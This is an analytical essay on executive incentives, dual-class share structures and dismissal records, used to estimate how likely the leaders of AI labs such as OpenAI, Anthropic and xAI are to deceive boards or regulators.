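Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), in *CEO incentives and earnings management*, studied American companies from 1994 to 2000. They divided the amount a chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price by the sum of that gain, salary and bonus. A chief executive with $50 million in shares and options and $1.5 million in salary and bonus would gain $500,000. The resulting ratio of 0.25 is close to the study's average.

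The study used accruals as a sign of manipulation. Accruals are the part of reported profit that does not match cash flow, such as sales on credit, and they are easier to distort than cash because they depend on managers' judgement. Among companies with less than $1 billion in assets, accruals averaged 8.9% of assets. Moving from the bottom quarter of the incentive ratio to the top quarter was associated with a rise in accruals of about 2% of assets, after adjustment for size, age, industry and other differences. At larger companies, which resemble the AI labs more closely, the same move was associated with a rise of only about 0.4% of assets.

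High accruals are weak evidence of fraud, because a fast-growing company that sells on credit has them too. Bergstresser and Philippon also found that chief executives cashed in more options in years of unusually high accruals. The extra amount was 0.022% of the company's value, or $2.2 million at a $10 billion company. Some chief executives may have been selling before inflated profits fell back, but others may just have been running companies that had a good year.

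*The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) found more misreporting at companies where the value of the chief executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. It found no such link for shares, long-term bonuses or salary.

*Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) covers the wave of restatements at the end of the 1990s boom. Misstatements were much more likely when the chief executive held very large amounts of in-the-money options, which let the holder buy shares for less than the current price. They were also more likely at companies that were raising money or whose chief executive chaired the board.

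Zhang, Bartol and colleagues (2008) found almost the reverse in *CEOs on the Edge*. Manipulation was more common when chief executives owned few shares and had out-of-the-money options, which are worthless unless the share price rises. Both results could be true, since some executives may cheat to protect a fortune and others because they have little to lose.

### Why other studies disagree

Young, fast-growing companies often pay in options, and they may also have complicated accounts and inexperienced finance staff. In a simple comparison, options could therefore look like the cause of errors that came from growth.

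One solution is to compare companies accused of fraud with similar companies that were not. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006) matched companies in SEC accounting cases with others of similar size in the same industry, and found no link between fraud and how much executives stood to gain from a higher share price. But the matched companies still differ in many other ways, and such samples are usually small.

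Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, instead matched companies by the predicted strength of their chief executives' stock incentives. They based the predictions on features such as company size, debt, board composition and the chief executive's tenure. Using data from 2001 to 2005, they formed 4,559 pairs of companies with similar predictions but different actual incentives, then counted the irregularities among the companies with stronger and weaker incentives.

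Stronger incentives went with slightly more lawsuits and SEC cases before matching, but were modestly linked to fewer after it. When Armstrong and his co-authors compared the top fifth of incentives with the fifth just below, they found 9 SEC cases in the top group and 29 in the other. This fits the original purpose of stock pay, to give managers a reason to protect the company.

Unmeasured differences could still explain the result, since a board might give more shares to a chief executive it already trusts. Armstrong and his co-authors say the SEC result would remain statistically significant unless such a difference changed the odds of receiving the stronger incentives more than sixfold. That can't be right, because a 3.2-fold change in those odds could by itself produce a split of 29 to 9.

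They also reanalysed a sample built like the one Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew had used. The standard method again showed no link, but a method that accounted for the pairing showed more fraud at the highest level of incentives, as did matching by pay. The result therefore depends on the statistical method, even for the same companies.

The results also depend on how researchers measure incentives. Suppose a share costs $100, and a lie is equally likely to raise it to $150 or lower it to $50. Someone who owns the share gains nothing on average. Someone with an option to buy at $100 makes $50 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, for an average gain of $25. An option to buy at $20 is worth $80 if used now, and the lie would make it worth $130 or $30, which still averages $80. So two executives can benefit equally from an honest rise in the share price, even though only one of them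 gains on average from lying.

Economists use "delta" to mean how much an executive's wealth changes with the share price, and "vega" to mean how much it changes with the share price's volatility. Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, examined both at 2,446 companies between 1992 and 2009. Delta on its own generally predicted misreporting, but in nearly every test the link vanished once they accounted for vega. Vega still predicted misreporting, including when they compared the same company in different years and when they matched companies by pay.

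Moving from the lowest tenth of vega to the highest was associated with a three-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of misreporting that led to a fraud-related restatement. The average chance was 3%, and learning that a company is in the highest tenth would raise the estimate to about 4.5%, which makes high vega a useful but not a strong warning sign. The result covers the five highest-paid executives together. The chief executive's own incentives had no further association with misreporting once the researchers accounted for the whole team's.

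Vega may reconcile some of the earlier findings, because executives with high delta often have high vega too. It doesn't explain the result of Efendi and his co-authors, because deep-in-the-money options have little vega. Most of this evidence comes from the 1990s and 2000s, and the rules have changed since. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (2026) points out that many studies of cash bonuses predate reforms to the design and disclosure of bonus plans.

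### Why booms breed fraud

In a boom, investors have less reason to check companies. Suppose a check costs $1 million and backing a bad company loses $20 million. If investors think that 10% of companies with good reports are bad, a check saves them $2 million on average and is worth the cost. If optimism lowers their estimate to 3%, a check saves only $600,000 on average, so they skip it. A weak company can then raise money with a false report.

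The model in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) predicts that fraud peaks towards the end of a boom and comes to light in the bust, when investors start checking companies again. But an even stronger boom can reduce fraud, because investors will fund companies with mediocre reports, so weak companies have less need to lie.

In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) found that fraud among American companies going public became more common as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less common when their optimism was extreme. They traced this pattern to changes in investors' monitoring and in executives' short-term pay. In *Pay for Short-Term Performance*, Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006) blamed the technology bubble for the pay scandals that followed it. In their theory, shareholders in a bubble may want managers to pursue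 a high share price now because they hope to sell to someone more optimistic.

Dyck and colleagues estimated that the fraud rate among large companies roughly halved after 2000–2001, which fits this account. So does the higher fraud rate among startups that raised their first money in hot markets. If AI companies are in a similar boom, a lack of exposed frauds in 2026 is weak evidence of honesty. A fraud rate taken from boom years already includes this effect.

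### When misconduct pays shareholders

In most of these studies, executives enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) considers misconduct that harms outsiders and benefits shareholders, such as selling a dangerous product. The May 2026 version of the model shows how a pay contract can weaken the law.

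In their example, a manager with 0.40% of the profits devotes 36% of the company's resources to a harmful activity. The government then introduces a fine that makes the activity 13% less profitable. If the contract stays the same, the manager cuts the activity to 26%, and social harm falls from 9.00 to 7.65 units. But the manager has less reason to work hard, so shareholders raise the profit share to 0.42%. The activity then rises to 30% and social harm to 8.17 units. The new contract undoes almost 40% of the fine's reduction in harm, even if nobody on the board intended to encourage misconduct.

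Stricter rules can also lead to more harm when the fine is small and fixed. If the law permits less harm than before, complying may cost more than the fine, so the company pays the fine and stops limiting the harm it does. Fining the manager personally is a stronger deterrent, but the company can partly offset the fine by giving the manager more shares, or cover it with insurance.

The model uses illustrative numbers and assumes that misconduct is profitable, so it can't show how often that is true. It is most relevant to a lab that might deceive a safety regulator. California's AI risk law, SB 53, has a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. A chief executive who owned 0.4% of a lab would bear $4,000 of that, although lost customers or a criminal case could cost far more. A board that cared only about shareholders would have little financial reason to object to the deception.

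### Financial incentives of AI lab leaders

Investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion in early 2026, and its annualised revenue in the autumn was about $50 billion. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year for ten years, and that OpenAI eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and trades at 20 times that profit. Its revenue would then have to reach about $436 billion, which requires growth of 24% a year, or more if the company issues new shares. That is demanding for a decade but far below its recent growth. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. The growth needed to justify the valuation is therefore not obviously impossible, but the adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter means that OpenAI depends on investors' continued confidence.

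Even the revenue figure depends on definitions. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, and accounting rules do not define it. Reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's at $70 billion. According to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the lab can count the full $100 or the net $80. Neither choice is deceptive if investors know which one the lab made, but counting the full amount does not increase profit. Comparing one lab's full figure with another's net figure would make the first lab look faster-growing or cheaper than it is.

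Executives benefit from a falsely high share price only if they can sell their shares or borrow against them. Private labs occasionally arrange share sales, such as the one in October 2025 in which OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Buyers in these sales rely heavily on what the company tells them. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. A listing gives executives a daily share price to worry about, but it also requires the company to publish audited accounts and makes lawsuits easier.

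The lab leaders' stakes vary widely. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta and takes a salary of $1, so the ratio that Bergstresser and Philippon used would be almost 1 for him. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 13% stake gains $1.3 billion when the share price rises 1%. But ordinary shares lose value as readily as they gain it, so they have high delta and little vega. If the 2013 results apply to founders, Zuckerberg's stake is not in itself a warning sign.

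Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's report on the company's share structure (2026). The pledges reduce what they personally gain from a higher share price, though a founder may care just as much about the money going to charity. Sundar Pichai receives most of his pay in Alphabet shares, whose price depends on advertising as well as AI.

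Elon Musk is the largest shareholder in SpaceX, which owns xAI. His pay at Tesla is a clearer example of pay that rewards risk. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved an award that gives him nothing until the company's market value reaches $2 trillion, then pays out in steps as that value rises to $8.5 trillion. The award has high vega when Tesla's market value is near a threshold, but it rewards success at Tesla rather than at xAI.

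Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and the company's restructuring in October 2025 did not give him any. By the usual measures, he would have no incentive to inflate OpenAI's value. He can still benefit indirectly through other investments. For example, he was a large shareholder in Reddit when it agreed in 2024 to supply data to OpenAI. The pressure Jensen described also applies to chief executives who own no shares, because they can lose their jobs and control of the company if they disappoint investors.

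## Founder control and dual-class shares

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). He can do this because Meta has a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had a dual-class structure, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

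### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder holds 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 million Class A shares with one vote each. The founder then has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%, while owning 10% of the company. With these share classes, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company has a majority of the votes whenever 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, so any stake above one-eleventh, or 9.1%, is enough.

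Suppose the founder can make the company buy a failing business from a relative. The deal costs the company $100 million and is worth $30 million to the founder. Someone who owned 60% of an ordinary company would bear $60 million of the loss and end up $30 million worse off. The founder, who owns 10%, bears only $10 million and ends up $20 million better off. A hired chief executive with a 10% stake would face the same temptation, but the other shareholders could vote out the directors who let it happen.

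Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, argue that founders with small stakes and secure votes are a greater risk than either majority owners or ordinary managers, because neither large losses nor the threat of dismissal restrains them. They found that more than 80% of dual-class companies had rules letting the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity. At more than 30% of these companies, less than 5% would be enough.

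A company can later widen the gap between a founder's votes and ownership by issuing shares with no votes. In 2016 Zuckerberg needed about 12.8% of Facebook, as Meta was then called, to keep a majority of the votes. He needed more than one-eleventh because other insiders also held ten-vote shares. The company planned to give every shareholder two nonvoting shares for each share they held, which would have let Zuckerberg sell two-thirds of his stake without losing any votes. He could then have kept control with about 4% of the company. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued.

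### Two predictions about fraud

A founder nobody can fire has less to fear from getting caught. Directors who owe their seats to the founder may also ask fewer questions. By this reasoning, dual-class companies should have more fraud.

Founders with secure control have less reason to lie about a bad quarter than an ordinary chief executive, who may lose the job for missing an earnings target. Jensen blamed that pressure for much accounting fraud. When Google listed in 2004, its founders promised investors that they would not smooth the company's results. Its dual-class structure made that promise easier to keep, because shareholders could not vote the founders out.

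This second argument applies to only some kinds of deception. A founder with secure control may still want a high share price to raise money, pay staff in shares or buy other companies. And freedom from quarterly targets gives an AI lab's leader no particular reason to be honest with a safety regulator.

### Evidence on value and private benefits

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American dual-class companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders had more of the votes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that as the gap between insiders' votes and ownership widened, chief executives received higher pay and more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Investors also valued the company's cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of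 it.

Other evidence on pay is less clear. *Controlled Companies in the Standard & Poor's 1500* (Kamonjoh, 2016) found that average chief executive pay was $3.3 million higher at dual-class companies with a controlling shareholder than at companies without one, but median pay was $1.16 million lower. A few very large pay packages, largely at media companies, raised the average.

Studies of shareholder returns also disagree. *Controlled Companies in the S&P 1500* (2012) found that controlled companies with several share classes did worse over ten years than companies without a controller, while controlled companies with a single share class did best. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with one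 class of shares trailed by 2.4 points.

None of these results measures fraud. A board can openly approve an enormous salary, and a bad acquisition may be an honest mistake. Investors might pay less for dual-class shares because they expect waste, even when they trust the accounts. Concealed fraud usually makes a company look more valuable, so a low valuation would be a poor sign of it.

### Evidence on misconduct

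The most direct evidence supports the second prediction. *The Quality of Earnings Information in Dual-Class Firms* (Palas and Solomon, 2022) compared companies traded in the United States from 2012 to 2017 and found that dual-class companies were less likely than single-class ones to restate their accounts. Their earnings were also steadier from quarter to quarter and better at predicting the next quarter's cash flow.

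Steady earnings alone are weak evidence of honesty, because executives can smooth them artificially. The link to later cash flow is stronger evidence, since cash is harder to fake, but it was statistically significant only one quarter ahead.

A low number of restatements can also mean that nobody is finding the errors. In *Admitting Mistakes*, Srinivasan, Wahid and Yu studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Among those from countries with a weak rule of law, companies with poor accounting controls did not restate more often, which suggests that many errors went unreported. Something similar could happen under a powerful founder, since Kamonjoh found fewer directors with financial expertise at controlled companies. But *Admitting Mistakes* did find that American companies with poor controls restated more often, so this is a smaller problem for the American results.

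By contrast, the international study *Information environment and earnings management of dual class firms around the world* (Li and Zaiats, 2017) found more signs of accrual manipulation at dual-class companies. Accruals are an imperfect sign of dishonesty, as the research on stock pay showed, and legal protections for investors differ between countries. Palas and Solomon describe earlier research as mixed.

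Studies of internal controls are inconclusive. The 2012 study of the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, found more material weaknesses at controlled companies than at others. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's accounting controls that could let a serious misstatement through. The study counted a company as controlled if one person or group held at least 30% of the votes, according to Investment Executive. Almost 4% of controlled companies had a material weakness in that study, and none did in Kamonjoh's follow-up. Each study included only a little over 100 controlled companies, so the earlier figure represents about four companies and the fall to zero could be chance.

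The most obvious misconduct risk from founder control is deals between a company and its insiders. An analysis by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that dual-class companies were more likely to have such deals with their chief executives. Kamonjoh put the average insider deal at controlled companies at $245.7 million, five times the figure elsewhere. Two companies accounted for nearly all of that, and without them the average was $4.2 million. These deals are legal if the company handles and discloses them properly, and the second COSO study found them almost as common at honest companies as at fraudulent ones.

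A dual-class structure is little reason to raise or lower the estimated likelihood of accounting fraud at a listed company. Among startups, however, those with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to commit fraud. The difference may be because listed companies must publish audited accounts, whoever controls the votes.

### Who can remove the leaders of AI labs

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so a leader's job security usually depends on who chooses the directors. Of the five companies, SpaceX and Meta have leaders who can't be removed against their will.

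| Company | Leader | Leader's economic stake | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | About 2% | A trust chooses most, and the co-founders normally choose the rest |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | None as of October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | About 42% | Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai | Very small | In practice, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |

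Musk has the most secure position. He owns 93.6% of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and has 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026), which cites the company's May filing. Under the filing, only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this "not common", because boards usually keep that power, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

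The clause could protect Musk even if he sold most of his stake. Reuters reporters Sen, Kerber and McGee explain that Class B shares turn into ordinary shares when their owner sells them. Suppose Musk holds 936 of 1,000 Class B shares and other people hold 64. If he sold 871 and the others kept theirs, 129 Class B shares would remain and he would hold 65 of them, a majority. He could therefore sell about 93% of his Class B shares and still be the only person able to remove himself.

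For now, though, Musk would bear a large part of any loss. He was due to hold 42.5% of SpaceX's equity after the listing, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO Is Designed to Keep Musk in Absolute Control*. For every $1 of value their companies lose, Musk loses about 42 cents and Zuckerberg about 13 cents. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, Zuckerberg has the more worrying combination of votes and ownership, although Musk is harder to dismiss. Meta's directors could formally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he has enough votes to replace them.

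Anthropic's structure doesn't give any one person that much power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Once Anthropic lists, a separate company owned by its seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, that share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. So if most of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote because they disagreed over whether Amodei had deceived them, the public shareholders would decide the outcome.

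The founders' voting share has no economic value, so their votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*). If he gave away 80% of that, as he has pledged, he would bear about 0.4% of any loss from a mistake or an abuse, instead of about 2%, and keep the same say over the founders' share.

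The trust is therefore the main check on Amodei, but it has weaknesses. One of the four board seats it fills was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees could probably remove a chief executive who had lost the staff's confidence, but they might fail if the staff still supported the chief executive.

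At OpenAI, the check on the chief executive is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the restructuring of October 2025, it appoints the company's directors and can replace them, although it owned only about a quarter of the company. Altman has no controlling vote, and an earlier board dismissed him in 2023, though he returned within days. But when the new structure began, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, and Altman sat on both boards. If he had misled the company's directors, most of the foundation's directors would therefore have been misled too.

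Alphabet's board could dismiss Pichai. Page and Brin, Google's founders, together held a little over half of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2024, so they can replace the board if it won't act. Dual-class shares can therefore make a chief executive easier to remove when someone else holds the votes. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations at Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis in August 2026, reports to Pichai.

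### Suits against controlling shareholders

Shareholders can also challenge a controller in court, but Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, made this harder in March 2025 with a law called SB 21. Before then, a controller's deal with their own company avoided close scrutiny in court only if both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. Both are still necessary when a controller buys out the other shareholders to take the company private.

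In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a state law known as SB21. Under this law, if Anthropic's founders wanted the company to buy a business they owned, they would no longer need to ask the public shareholders, provided a committee of independent directors approved the purchase. Meeting the law's conditions protects directors and controllers from damages as well as court orders, according to Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*.

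The committee has to know the relevant facts, so the law should not protect a founder who lied to the committee. Shareholders would still have to discover the lie, and SB 21 limited the records they can demand, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. The law doesn't change federal rules against securities fraud.

SpaceX, xAI's parent company, is incorporated in Texas, and its filing requires shareholders to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. If courts uphold this requirement, a fraud at SpaceX might never appear in counts of securities class actions.

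## Chief executives removed for misconduct

Fraud statistics leave out many lies to the board, but a chief executive can still be fired for telling one. Dismissal records are therefore another way to estimate how often leaders deceive the people who oversee them, although the records group deception with affairs, bullying and other misconduct.

### Why 39% becomes about 1%

In 2018, ethical lapses accounted for 39% of forced departures of chief executives at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, poor financial performance for 35%, and conflicts with the board for 13% (Rasche, 2019, *More CEOs Sacked For Ethical Failure Than For Poor Financial Performance*). The figures come from an annual study by Strategy&, the consulting arm of the accounting firm PwC.

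The 39% sounds alarming because it leaves out everyone who kept the job or left by choice. Strategy&'s *What happens after a legendary CEO departs?* reports that 17.5% of the companies changed chief executive that year, and that 20% of those changes were forced. The chance that a chief executive lost the job over an ethical lapse in 2018 was therefore:

17.5% × 20% × 39% = 1.4%

From Day One's *Why More CEOs Are Getting Bounced for Ethical Lapses* reports 89 forced departures. Of those, 39% is about 35 chief executives at 2,500 companies, which is again 1.4%.

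Misconduct's share of forced departures can also rise because boards fire fewer chief executives for poor results. *Are CEOs Less Ethical Than in the Past?* (Karlsson, Aguirre and Rivera, 2017), an article on an earlier round of the same study, reports that forced exits fell from 31.1% of all departures in 2007–2011 to 20.3% in 2012–2016. Exits over ethical lapses rose by about a third, from 3.9% of all departures to 5.3%, but their share of forced exits doubled from 13% to 26%.

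In the United States and Canada, exits over ethical lapses rose from 1.6% to 3.3% of all departures between the same two periods. About 14% of chief executives there left in 2016, so 3.3% of departures is roughly 0.5% of chief executives a year. At the largest companies in North America and Western Europe, ethical lapses accounted for 7.8% of departures, or a little over 1% of chief executives a year if turnover was similar to the global average. A chart in the article labels the 7.8% as a share of chief executives rather than of departures, which would make the risk look about seven times as high.

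Associations Now's *Report CEO Turnover and Ethical Lapses on the Rise Globally* (2019) describes 2018 as the worst year for forced exits in a decade. Karlsson and colleagues had counted only 18 dismissals for ethical lapses in 2016. The #MeToo movement against sexual harassment explains part of the jump. Five S&P 500 chief executives lost their jobs over personal conduct in 2018, compared with one in the previous five years combined, according to Lambert's *#MeToo Pushes CEO Firings to a 15-Year High* (2019). That is a 25-fold rise in the yearly rate. Executives' behaviour can't have worsened that much in a year, so boards must have become less willing to overlook misconduct.

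Karlsson and colleagues also found that ethical lapses caused 24% of dismissals among chief executives who chaired their own boards and 17% among the rest. They conclude that holding both jobs increases the risk of ethical lapses, but the gap could arise entirely because chief executives who chair the board are harder to fire for poor results. For example, if four of every 1,000 chief executives in each group lost their jobs over ethical lapses, and boards fired another 13 of those who chaired the board and 20 of the rest for other reasons, the shares would be 24% and 17%.

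### How researchers decide why someone left

American companies must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but the SEC does not generally require them to give a reason. Dismissing someone "for cause", meaning for a breach listed in the employment contract, can lead to a long lawsuit, so many boards prefer to negotiate a resignation. The medical-device company Stryker first announced that its chief executive had left "for family reasons", although the board had dismissed him over an affair with a former employee.

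Researchers therefore have to infer the reason from filings and press reports. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) sorts 4,141 departures from American companies of all sizes into eight categories. It codes 870 as dismissals for poor job performance and 153 as dismissals for personal issues, which covers behaviour or breaches of company policy, such as cheating on expenses. The researchers treated a departure as voluntary unless they found sufficient evidence that it was forced, so the 153 probably leaves out many quiet removals. A 2024 update of *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021) extended the public dataset to cover 1992 to 2023.

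Gentry and colleagues compared their coding with three earlier datasets and found disagreement in 10 to 25% of cases about whether a departure was a dismissal. Gary Butler left the payroll company ADP days after his arrest on a domestic violence charge. One dataset recorded his departure as a dismissal and another as a routine succession. One dataset also recorded Daniel Mudd's departure from the mortgage company Fannie Mae as routine, although Gentry and colleagues link it to SEC charges.

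The research firm exechange instead scores each departure from 0 to 10, adding points for signs such as short notice, a falling share price and lukewarm praise from the board. It counts a departure as forced if it scores 8 or more. By this measure, 39.8% of departures from the 3,000 largest American listed companies in 2025 were forced, according to its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025). That percentage covers forced exits for any reason, so its closeness to PwC's 39% is a coincidence. Only 44 of the 2,705 departures since 2017, or 1.6%, involved allegations of misconduct.

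About 31% of the announcements, covering more than 800 departures, gave no reason. If 5% of those departures involved misconduct, the true number of cases would be almost twice the known number.

| Source | Companies | Period | Departures over misconduct | Yearly chance per chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy& | 2,500 largest worldwide | 2018 | About 35 | 1.4% |
| Karlsson and colleagues | 2,500 largest worldwide | 2016 | 18 | 0.7% |
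| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500 | 2000–2018 | 153 | About 0.5% |
| exechange | Russell 3000 | 2017–2025 | 44 | About 0.2% |

The last two rates assume 1,500 and 3,000 chief executives in every year. The rows differ partly because they use different definitions. PwC counts a chief executive who loses the job because of other employees' misconduct or an environmental disaster, even if the chief executive deceived nobody. The rates in the table imply that a chief executive has about a 2% to 13% chance of being removed for misconduct over ten years in the job.

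Directors' accounts also suggest that such exits are a small share of departures. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* by NACD, an American association of company directors, five of 150 respondents (3.3%) named ethical concerns as a main reason for their company's latest change of chief executive. The share rises to 3.8% if the 18 respondents who had seen no recent change are excluded.

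### Lies to the board and other misconduct

Very few of these departures were openly about deception. Of exechange's 44 cases, seven involved relationships with employees and six involved disrespectful behaviour. Four involved breaches of fiduciary duty, the obligation to put the company's interests before one's own, one involved bribery and one involved private tax fraud. In another 14, the company said only that the chief executive had violated its standards. Four breaches of fiduciary duty in nine years at 3,000 companies is about one a year for every 6,750 chief executives.

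Lying is much more common in a sample of scandals that reached the press. In *Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, Larcker and Tayan identified 38 incidents between 2000 and 2015 in which a chief executive's questionable but not strictly illegal behaviour received substantial coverage. In 34% of them, the chief executive had reportedly lied to the board or shareholders about a personal matter, such as a criminal record or a false qualification. Another 21% involved affairs or sexual relations with subordinates or contractors. Larcker and Tayan assigned each incident to one category, so they may have counted some cases in which a chief executive lied about an affair only as affairs.

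Personal misconduct can also lead to fraud charges, as it did at McDonald's. The company dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee. It agreed to treat the dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep pay worth more than $40 million. In July 2020 it discovered that, during its investigation, he had failed to disclose improper relationships with other employees, and it later recovered the pay. The SEC (2023) charged him with misleading investors about his departure. He accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director, without admitting or denying the findings.

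A dataset that ended in 2019 would record this case as a relationship with a subordinate. His concealment is more relevant to whether a chief executive would deceive a safety regulator, and the directors missed it even while investigating him.

Mark Hurd's departure from Hewlett-Packard in 2010 is similarly hard to classify. It began with a contractor's harassment complaint. The company said it had found no breach of its harassment policy but had found that Hurd filed inaccurate expense reports that concealed a personal relationship with the contractor. At Yahoo in 2012, an activist investor revealed that the new chief executive, Scott Thompson, did not have the computer science degree listed in his official biography. Yahoo's directors had hired him without noticing that the claim was false, though it was easy to check.

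### Why boards learn late and act slowly

Directors depend on management for information, so they often hear of problems late. Larcker and Tayan note that others in a company often learn of misconduct before the board does, and that the board may respond only once reports are widespread. In PwC's study, chief executives dismissed for ethical lapses had served a median of 6.5 years, compared with 4.8 years for those dismissed for other reasons. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that good results may have protected the first group from scrutiny.

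Directors do not always act when they learn that a chief executive has lied. Boards dismissed the chief executive in 58% of the incidents Larcker and Tayan studied, and some chief executives who had lied to the board or shareholders kept their jobs. One dismissal came nine years after the press first covered the incident.

In *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms*, Beneish, Marshall and Yang (2016) studied 427 chief executives of companies that had intentionally misreported their finances, and found that 57% kept their jobs after the misreporting came to light. Directors were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who had a poor record or an obvious successor on the board. Directors were 15% more likely to keep one if, while the accounts were false, they had sold unusual amounts of stock at the same time as the chief executive. Beneish and colleagues interpret the joint selling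 as a sign of trust and shared information, but directors who profited might also want to avoid a thorough investigation.

Chief executives are five times more likely to lose their jobs over personal misconduct than over financial misconduct, according to the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*. The underlying study compared 59 personal scandals with more than 300 financial ones between 1997 and 2020. In the University of Denver's *Personal scandals sink CEOs faster than financial fraud, research shows*, one of the researchers says that roughly half of chief executives survive a financial scandal. Five times 50% is 250%, so "five times" can't be a ratio of probabilities. It is probably a ratio of odds, which would mean that about 83% leave after a personal scandal and 50% after a financial one.

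The researchers' explanation is that a chief executive can blame someone else for false accounts but not for an affair. Sometimes that excuse is true, so a board that keeps its chief executive after a restatement is not necessarily protecting someone who lied.

Outside pressure can also reverse a board's decision. Jensen Huang, the founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and the company's announcement gave no reason, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) reports that he had admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. The chairman said the board did not intend to reinstate him, but it did so six days later, after what it called input from senior levels of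 the US government.

Nvidia said its directors were satisfied with Huang's candour, although their own investigation had not finished. The company has not announced any finding that he misled them. The case shows that a government can influence who runs a company it considers strategically important. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors helped bring him back within days.

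### What exposure costs an executive

People formally accused of financial misrepresentation usually face severe consequences. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and employers had explicitly fired most of them. About 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

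The 93% is consistent with the later study, in which 57% kept their jobs, because Karpoff and colleagues counted only people whom the government had named as responsible, rather than everyone who ran a company with false accounts, and followed them for longer. Some would have left anyway. If 10% of executives change jobs each year, about 41% do so within five years. Among chief executives at misreporting companies, estimated turnover ranges from 29% for founders to 88% for those the SEC named in court filings.

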